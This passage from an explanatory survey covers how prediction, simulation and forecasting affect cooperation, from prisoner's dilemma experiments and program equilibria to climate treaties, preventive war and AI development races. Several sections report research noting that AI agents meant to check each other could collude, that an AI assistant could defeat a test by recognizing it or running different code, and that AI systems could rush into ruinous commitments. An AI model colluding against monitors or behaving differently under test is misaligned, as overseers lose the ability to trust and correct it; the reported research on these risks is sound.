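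Unravelling seems to have stopped because 36 of the 94 players, nearly 40%, almost never defected first. They did this even though they earned less than the others from the second day on. In an exit survey, 33 of the 36 said they had deliberately resisted the temptation to defect. The other players learned to cooperate for most of each game and defect near the end. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled all the way to round 1 without any such resilient cooperators, but stabilized if they made up more than about 10% of players.

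A simple calculation gives the same figure. If all the other selfish players defect from the first round, a selfish player who cooperates until round 10 gains 18 points against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against anyone else. That is worthwhile if more than 10% of players are resilient cooperators. If 40% are, and the other selfish players defect from round 8, waiting until round 10 earns as many points as defecting first, in round 7. In the experiment, selfish players first defected in round 8.2 on average.

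The setting favoured cooperation because the payoffs made cooperating less risky than in most earlier experiments, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again. The first day's play would not have shown who the resilient cooperators were. More than 40% of players seemed to be conditional cooperators at first, but some of them gave in after days of being exploited. A model trained on early behaviour would have misclassified those players as resilient.

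### When players can react almost at once

In the experiments so far, a defector keeps its advantage for a whole round. If the partner can respond sooner, the gain from defecting first shrinks.

Suppose the game runs continuously for a fixed time, with the same payoffs as a rate, so that steady cooperation earns 3 over the whole game. Each player needs a fraction τ of the game to react. If B is going to defect at some point, A would do best to defect just before B does. If A instead never defects first, it misses an extra 2 for a time τ. It also gets 0 instead of 1 for a time τ, until it responds to B. The total loss is

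[(5 − 3) + (1 − 0)] × τ = 3τ,

however early or late B defects. In a ten-round game τ is 0.1, so the loss is 0.3, or 10% of what steady cooperation earns. If τ is 0.01, the loss is only 1%. Defecting much too early costs far more, because A then gives up 2 for most of the time that cooperation would have lasted.

In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea built on earlier work by Roy Radner to derive this result, and tested it in games that lasted exactly 60 seconds. Some pairs could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, some could switch only eight times, and some had to make a single choice. Players earned 10 each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone earned 0. The payoffs for mutual defection and for defecting alone varied.

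| Payoff of a lone defector | Payoff of mutual defection | Median cooperation, continuous play | Median cooperation, eight moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% |

With a single choice, median cooperation was zero at all these payoffs. In continuous play, the median pair cooperated until the last few seconds, even though a clock on the screen showed the time remaining. Players typically took about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the game, to respond to a defection. In other sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of moves from 2 to 60. Cooperation never took hold with two or four moves, but it rose steadily with more moves and nearly reached the continuous level at 60.

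Fast reactions can explain cooperation before a known end only if players are willing to ignore small gains. Defecting first still brings a small gain at any reaction time above zero, so a player who pursued every advantage would try to defect just before its partner, and cooperation could still unravel by backward induction.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, found that people sometimes cooperate more when they know when a game will end. Their subjects could switch actions about six times a second. In games with an expected length of 20 seconds, they cooperated 63% of the time when the length was fixed and 52% when it was random. In 60-second games, the rates were nearly equal, at 66% and 67%. Final defections also began later as subjects gained experience, the opposite of what Embrey and colleagues found. In the 60-second games with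 a fixed length, they began about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five.

Bigoni and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that comes close to testing perfect forecasting. They took the lengths that had come up by chance in the short random games and announced each one to new subjects before play began. Cooperation averaged 57%, compared with 52% when subjects did not know the length in advance, and 78% of players started by cooperating, compared with 66%. Subjects were more likely to start by cooperating when they knew the game would be long.

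None of the standard theories predicts that people will cooperate more when they know when the game will end. Bigoni and colleagues think the effect comes from how people learn. When a game with a random end happens to stop after a few seconds, a defector comes out ahead because their partner has had little time to respond. Players who have had several of these short games take longer to learn that cooperation usually pays.

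They suggest that the same forces may explain why the two ferry companies on the English Channel raised their prices substantially as the opening of the Channel Tunnel approached. Backward induction would instead predict a price war, since the companies could see the end of their shared market. An earlier explanation was that the companies had less to fear from regulators because the tunnel would soon bring prices down anyway.

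Both continuous-time experiments let players see each other's actions immediately and without error. In practice, reaction time also includes the time it takes to detect a defection. If partners in a ten-month project learn of each other's defections a month late, τ is at least 0.1, as in a ten-round game, however quickly they then respond. Monitoring that cut the lag to three days would reduce τ to about 0.01 if they could also respond at once. Better monitoring can therefore offset some of the harm from knowing when the relationship will end. But faster reactions may not help when signals are noisy. In the experiment with two sellers who saw only a noisy market price, those who could react fastest did not collude best.

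## Predicting what the other party will choose

In the continuous games, cooperation lasted because players could respond to a defection within about a second. A party that can predict its partner's choices could respond to a defection before it happens. Cooperation may then be in both parties' interest even in a game they play only once.

Suppose A and B play a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. B first receives a prediction of A's choice, which is right with probability p whichever choice A makes. B cooperates if it expects A to cooperate and defects otherwise. If A cooperates, B does too with probability p, so A expects 3p. If A defects, it gets 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so it expects

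p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

A does better by cooperating if 3p > 5 − 4p, so the prediction accuracy p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. At an accuracy of 60%, A expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. At 90%, A expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. For any payoffs, the threshold is (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].

The result depends on B's rule as well as the accuracy of the prediction. If B only wanted the highest payoff from this round, it would defect after either prediction. B therefore needs a reason to keep to the rule, such as a reputation to protect or a program it can't change in time.

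High overall accuracy is not enough either. If 90% of people cooperate, a model that always predicts cooperation is right 90% of the time, yet anyone who defects against it gets a payoff of 5. The incentive to cooperate depends on how often the model is right about cooperators (p₁) and how often it is right about defectors (p₂). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if 3p₁ + 4p₂ > 5.

### Whether the choice affects the prediction

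This calculation treats A's choice as evidence of what B has predicted. Causal decision theorists reject that step because they judge an act only by what it would cause, and B has already made its prediction when A chooses. If B will cooperate with probability x, A expects 3x from cooperating and 1 + 4x from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + x whatever x is. Philosophers have the same dispute over Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969, in which a person decides whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them.

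The disagreement disappears if A's decision influences B's response. For example, if B can read A's face while A is deciding, a causal decision theorist can also conclude that A should cooperate. But if B made its prediction last week from A's old bank statements, A can't change it now, and only someone who counts A's choice as evidence of what B predicted would apply the 5/7 threshold.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, model people who believe that others can partly see what they are about to do. In the standard definition of a best response, A's beliefs about B stay the same when A considers switching from one action to another. Capraro and Halpern let those beliefs change. A intends to cooperate and thinks that B will cooperate with probability β. But if A switched to defecting, B would notice with probability α and defect too. With the payoffs used here, A should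 cooperate if

3β ≥ 1 + 4β(1 − α), or α ≥ (1 + β)/(4β).

If A is sure that B means to cooperate, a 50% chance of being noticed (α) is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B means to cooperate (β), α must be at least 75%. If β is below one third, cooperation is not worthwhile even when detection is certain.

Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous single-round experiments, where participants can't see each other's faces. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, and they cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. The model correctly implies that people cooperate more when cooperation brings a larger benefit or costs less. But simple altruism would also explain that pattern, and Capraro and Halpern assume a value of α rather than measuring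 it.

### Predicting a stranger from past behaviour

Someone dealing with a stranger may have only a few reports of how that person treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, both players see a small sample of their partner's past actions. A few members follow fixed strategies regardless of their interests, so a record of defection suggests that a partner may defect again.

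With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such records cannot sustain cooperation, however many past actions each player sees. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so defection is most tempting against a partner with a clean record. If players cooperate with anyone, they cooperate with those who look most likely to defect. A player who always defects would then receive the most cooperation, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

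The result reverses if a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, as would happen if a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Players who see at least two of a partner's past actions can then sustain cooperation by cooperating if they see no defections, sometimes defecting if they see one, and defecting if they see two or more.

With the original payoffs, cooperation still fails if the sample also shows what each past opponent did. It becomes possible if the sample shows only how the partner treated opponents who cooperated, because players can then punish a defector without damaging their own records. Heller and Mohlin proved that this kind of record can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, so leaving out part of a person's history can make the rest more useful. Their strongest negative result assumes that players respond only to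 the partner's record. If players can also use their own history or the date, the theory rules out only full cooperation.

### Programs that read each other

A party could go further and show its partner the procedure that will make its choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

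Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the other gets at most 1. The causal decision theorist has no objection here, because the text that A submits causes the other program's response. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for single-round games. Programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players can reach with independently chosen strategies, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to.

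Comparing texts is fragile because two people who write slightly different versions of this program will defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It would be better to respond to what the other program does, and the obvious way to find that out is to run it. But if both programs run each other and copy the result, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

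Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to stop the simulation at random. The program has three steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program with this program as its opponent.
3. Do whatever that program did.

When two copies meet, step 2 starts a chain of simulations, which step 1 eventually ends. At ε = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice at step 3, and so on back to the start. The two copies therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a 10% chance of cooperating at step 1. Against a program that always defects, a copy defects 90% of the time, so the defector averages 1.4 instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating.

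The program works like tit for tat, with δ replaced by 1 − ε, the probability that the chain continues. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of the program are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. If ε is higher, a player could gain by submitting a program that defects some of the time. This limit matches the earlier result that tit for tat needs a δ of at least 2/3.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and if ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, so all simulations stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

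Other programs look for a proof instead of running a simulation. The one Andrew Critch analysed in 2019 searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The reasoning looks circular when two copies meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circle. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P had a proof, the programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. Critch showed that this still works when the programs search only proofs of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough.

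Two players don't need to choose the same method to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the randomly stopped simulation and the proof-based program cooperate with each other. Proofs may be impractical if the other program is a large neural network, because it is hard to prove anything about what it will do, while simulation only requires being able to run it.

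Most real parties can see only part of how their partner makes decisions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a possible danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could collude. Language models can already predict some programs' behaviour from their code. The best model tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) was right 88% of the time about whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

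### When only one side can look

Examining a partner's software usually takes resources, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI investment assistant from a company called Bobble. The table shows their gains and losses in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

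| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts Bobble** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted the assistant Bobble with her savings, it would gain more by stealing them than by cooperating, so in equilibrium she walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run Bobble in a test environment and learn what it will do. If she always tested it, Bobble would always cooperate and the test would be a waste of money, but if she never did, it would steal her savings. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice therefore randomizes whether to test, and Bobble randomizes whether to cooperate.

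Simulating Bobble costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting against blind trust. It is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. At these rates, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

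If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often. Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. Simulation is not worthwhile if it costs more than $20,000. Even cheap simulation does not guarantee trust, because there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

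Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It covers games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player who might be simulated could commit to an action in advance. Except in games with certain ties in payoffs, simulation then creates a new equilibrium that is better for both, provided the simulating player gives up little enough of their payoff to use it. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because defecting is the best reply to whatever the simulation shows. Simulation therefore helps there only if the player using it has also committed to reward cooperation.

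In other games, simulation can harm either player or both:

- In a guessing game where one player wins what the other loses, simulation can only help the player who uses it and hurt the other.
- Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free and optional. In one example, Alice would normally get 2 and Bob 1. If Bob expects her to simulate him and respond to what she sees, he can switch to an action to which her best reply gives her 1 and him 2.
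- Two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the other can cheaply simulate how that partner picks passwords, the money is no longer safe. The partner with the account therefore refuses the project, and both lose.

These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate. Bobble could defeat the simulation by giving Alice code that differs from what Bobble later runs, or by building an assistant that can recognize a test.

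### Partners who adapt

Prediction can also let one party exploit another that adapts to it. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself a fixed multiple of its partner's gain over mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A can secure three times B's gain with the following strategy:

| Previous round | Probability that A cooperates |
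|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

B's best response to A's strategy, called extortion, is to cooperate every time. A then averages 3.73 per round and B 1.91. Extortion works if A can predict that B will adjust to whatever gives B the highest score. If B always defects instead, both average 1 per round, as do two players who both use extortion.

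Learning programs can discover extortion for themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained agents that could observe a partner over many games while it learned. These agents found that they could influence what their partner learned, and they used this to extort ordinary learners, which treat a partner as a fixed part of their surroundings. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

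Agents trained in a mixed group of both types also learned to cooperate with their own type, but when all the agents in a group could influence learning, they ended up defecting against each other. Even a mixed group defected when the same neural network was trained with an earlier method, M-FOS. In a game where two players pick apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing, agents trained with the new method earned more than those trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less.

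*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler route to the same outcome. Agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against programs with randomly chosen fixed rules. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game, and they learned to find the best response within a few rounds. Adapting this quickly made them vulnerable to extortion, and as the learning agents tried to extort each other, they moved towards cooperation. Agents ended up cooperating under both of the learning methods used to train them.

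Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection in two comparison versions. One removed the programs with fixed rules. The other gave each agent its partner's identity at the start, including the exact rule if the partner was not another learner. These agents had better information about their partners than the agents that learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues argue that because these agents did not need to infer how a partner was playing, they never learned to adapt during a game, so their partners could not influence how they played.

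When Weis and colleagues used one of the methods to train two extorting agents together, some pairs began to cooperate but later returned to defection. The networks were small and played only one simple game, so the experiment is weak evidence about how larger AI systems would treat each other.

### Racing to commit

An adaptable player could protect itself from extortion by committing never to give in, but the other side could commit first to never backing down. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can start a race in which each side tries to commit before it learns what the other will do. The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, and it makes threats if it expects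 the other side to give in.

For example, suppose two parties have 10 units to divide. If neither commits to a demand, they split the units equally. If only one commits to demanding 8, it gets 8, because the other prefers 2 to nothing. If both commit, there is no deal and both get nothing. When neither can see what the other has done, each commits 60% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Both therefore commit 36% of the time, and each party gets 3.2 on average instead of the 5 it would get from an equal split.

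Better prediction may not prevent this. If A knows that B can predict its commitments, A can commit to demanding 8 and rely on B to accept 2. The ability to predict A then puts B at a disadvantage, just as simulation hurt Alice when Bob expected her to use it. B would do better to commit before predicting A's choice, and A has the same reason to commit before predicting B's.

Kokotajlo worries most that agents will commit before they have thought carefully. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they follow different theories of fair bargaining. Each therefore regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments lead to war.

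One objection is that capable agents would foresee such disasters and wait. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the value of thinking longer against the risk that the other side commits first, and would therefore commit too early. A second objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software can bind itself by changing its own code, that its threats may be more credible, and that it may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A third is that any agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment would be too incompetent to do much harm. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

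*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that agents refuse to simulate each other until they have made their own commitments, so that neither can gain by committing first. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw in that argument, and then claimed only that the proposal would stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

Conditional commitments, such as Oesterheld's program, avoid the race when both sides agree on what cooperation means, but they do not settle how to divide the gains. Tennenholtz's theorem allows equilibria with many different divisions, and two programs that each require a different division may never cooperate. A mandatory delay before commitments become binding would give the parties time to notice the conflict and withdraw, but they would have to agree on the delay before either had committed.

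Kokotajlo supports his case with arguments and simple games rather than experiments, and he says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

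## Forecasting who will gain and who will fall behind

Unlike parties in a commitment race, parties to many agreements don't know what each division of the gains would give them. When the two farmers agreed to share the cost of a drainage ditch, neither knew whose land was more likely to flood, so an equal split seemed fair to both.

In 1985 Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on a rule more easily when they don't know where it will leave them, because they tend to choose one they could accept wherever they end up. The political scientist Oran Young later applied this idea, known as the veil of uncertainty, to environmental treaties. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, contrasts it with the opposite conclusion of Richard Cooper, who studied the history of treaties against contagious diseases and found that governments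 rarely cooperated until they had largely settled what would work. Cooper's conclusion concerns governments that don't know whether anyone will gain, rather than who will.

### When one side learns that it will lose

Suppose two countries on opposite banks of a river can build a flood barrier for 8 and split the cost equally. The barrier will be worth 10 to one country and 2 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one that gains more. Before any forecast, each expects

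½ × 10 + ½ × 2 − 4 = 2,

so both sign. After a perfect forecast, one country expects to gain 6 and the other to lose 2. The second refuses, and nobody builds a barrier that would have been worth 12 in total.

A less accurate forecast might do no harm. If it is right with probability ρ, the country it identifies as the loser expects 2ρ + 10(1 − ρ) − 4, or 6 − 8ρ. That country still signs if ρ is at most 75%.

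Signing before the forecast arrives helps only if the parties can't easily leave. If the barrier needs the same contributions every year, the losing country is 2 worse off each year that it stays. Threatening to end the agreement won't make it stay, because it would be better off without one. But if the countries' luck varies randomly each year and the forecast covers only the coming year, the loser weighs a loss of 2 now against an expected gain of 2 in each later year. It stays if its discount factor δ is at least 1/2. A forecast of a lasting disadvantage is therefore much more damaging to the agreement than a forecast of one bad year.

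The winner could also pay the loser between 2 and 6 to stay. Another remedy is to sign for a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* reports that, in a random sample of treaties, states used fixed terms more often when they were more uncertain about future benefits.

### Climate treaties

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled the same problem with three countries that can each cut pollution. The countries have the same costs but will benefit by different amounts, and at first none knows which of these amounts it will get. Each country decides whether to join a treaty. Members then choose the cuts that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

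For example, suppose each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and a country that cuts y units pays y²/2. Before the forecast, each country expects each unit to be worth 2 to it. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would cut 2 units while the others cut 4 each, and would expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. No country gains by leaving, so the treaty holds.

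Once the countries know their benefits, the same treaty gives them 0, 18 and 36. The country with the least at stake would get 10.5 by leaving, so it leaves. No two-country treaty is stable either. Total cuts fall from 18 units to 6, and the combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. In Na and Shin's model, the full treaty is always stable before the countries learn their benefits and never stable afterwards, when either two countries cooperate or none do.

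Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?* extended the model to any number of countries. With four or more, the stable treaty has three members if it is negotiated before learning and two if it is negotiated after. Payments between members can reverse the harm from learning first. In the example, the three countries would need 51 in total to stay in the treaty, and it gives them 54. With payments and at least ten countries, full information raises the combined payoff, because very different countries gain more from sharing out the cuts efficiently. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extended the model to many countries but found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Na and Shin's result therefore depends on its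 conditions and does not hold in general.

Information can do harm even when it doesn't separate winners from losers. In *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008), N identical countries each choose whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a gain of 1 but reduces every country's payoff by γ, which may turn out to be high or low but is the same for all. The model builds on a one-period version by Kolstad (2007) and a two-period version by Ulph (2004).

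Members stop polluting only if there are enough of them to benefit from doing so, which takes 1/γ members, rounded up. The stable treaty has exactly that number. If one member left, the rest would start polluting again, so each member's choice determines whether the others pollute. In a larger treaty, a member could leave and the rest would still not pollute.

Suppose there are 20 countries and the damage parameter γ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the countries never learn which, they act on the average of 0.3, and the treaty has four members. If they learn before joining, the treaty has ten members when γ is 0.1 and two when it is 0.5.

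| When countries learn the damage | Average number of members | Average total gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 20 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | 9 |
| Before joining | 6 | 14 |

Kolstad found in 2007 that learning before joining raises average membership. But it lowers the total gain, because the treaty is smallest when the damage is worst. Learning after joining is usually worse still, although a larger treaty can also be stable if low damage is likely enough.

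This result depends on countries facing an all-or-nothing choice. When Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much to cut, the treaty stayed at three members after news about a benefit common to all. The news raised the combined payoff because countries could match their cuts to the benefit.

### A known danger threshold

Forecasts can also make cooperation much easier. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost each player about €15. Before buying chips, players announced a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

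When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 avoided catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to miss it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of reaching it.

The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 15 chips each, a player who withholds five expensive chips saves €4.75 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip within the range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1/w. An expensive chip is then worth its price only if

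15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1, or w ≤ 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
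| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicts. A forecast that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 30 would have achieved little.

Forecasts of real thresholds are likely to improve only after cooperation has begun. In Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups of six contributed over ten rounds towards an unknown threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range significantly raised later contributions. By the end, 70% of groups given the narrower range had contributed at least $120, the average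 threshold, compared with 40% of those given the wider range and 30% of those given no warning. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant.

Knowing the exact threshold also helps less when reaching it is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later experiment with 750 people, included a threshold that required three-quarters of the players' money. Only 64% of groups reached it when they knew exactly where it was, compared with 28% when it could be up to a third higher or lower.

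A forecast of who will gain and who will fall behind leaves the party expected to fall behind with less to lose if cooperation fails. By contrast, a precise forecast of a threshold makes each party's contribution decisive, so a defector brings the catastrophe on itself. As Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". News that affects everyone equally is not enough to sustain broad cooperation. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, all 20 countries learn the level of damage, which is the same for each, but when it is high, two members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile and the other 18 have no reason to join.

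### Fear of future weakness

A party that expects to lose from an agreement can refuse to sign, but one that expects to become weaker than its rival may have a reason to attack first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight, since war is destructive and both sides would do better to agree on its likely result in advance. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A rising power may want to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong.

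Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 a year, and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war would cost each side 1 and give the winner everything from then on. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A.

A now learns that from next year its chance of winning will be only 40%. To keep the peace, B can give A everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, B could get 6 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 5 in a settlement, which leaves at most 5 for A. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to A. That is less than A expects to get by fighting now, so A attacks.

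In general, if A's chance of winning falls from p to p′ and war costs each side c, no peaceful settlement can satisfy A when

p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p′/(1 − δ) + c].

If A's chance fell only to 50%, waiting could be worth up to 6.4, and the two could keep the peace. A large and rapid decline is dangerous because one year's concessions cannot make up for it.

The forecast matters here because uncertainty about future power can prevent war. If A thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to fall to 40% or stay at 70%, waiting is worth up to 6.85. A has to attack only if it thinks the probability of decline is above about 81%. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a similar point with a model in which states estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know their future power.

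Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. B chooses whether to arm, and the threat of war can influence that choice. If A can detect an arms programme before the weapons are ready, it can threaten to attack as soon as B starts one. B then has no reason to start, so A's power does not fall and the two sides remain at peace.

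If B can arm in secret, it may hope to finish its weapons before A finds out. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B has a hidden programme that would cut A's chance of winning to 40%. This is above the 81% threshold for attacking, so A attacks, although B may be innocent. Now suppose A has monitoring that would reveal a programme 60% of the time, and it has found nothing. The probability that B is arming falls to 0.36/0.46, or 78%, which is below the threshold, so a peaceful settlement is possible again.

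When monitoring is imperfect, A may see no sign of arming and feel reassured even though B is arming, so B still has some temptation to try. The result that peace prevails requires A to observe the investment perfectly and early enough to act within the breakout time. Better monitoring cannot help when A's decline comes from B's economic growth, because there is no hidden decision to deter. A better forecast of that growth could make war more likely.

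### Races for a dangerous technology

Two rivals developing the same technology may each prefer a careful race but fear that the other will win by taking more risks. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of such a race between teams building advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins, and its technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

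Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. Doing so is worth about s − d, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team holds back only if

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d/e.

At an enmity of 1, a leader with a known lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 without losing its lead, which means an 80% risk of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

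If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, a small cut in safety is less tempting because it will probably not change who wins. The table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams under these assumptions.

| What each team knows | Capability up to 2, enmity 1 | Capability up to 1, enmity 1 | Capability up to 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 0% |
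| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. But once a team knows its own capability, learning its rival's can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why the effect can go either way. It models states racing to use a powerful but dangerous military technology. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The paper also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The 2016 model describes the most decisive kind of race, because the fastest team always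 wins.

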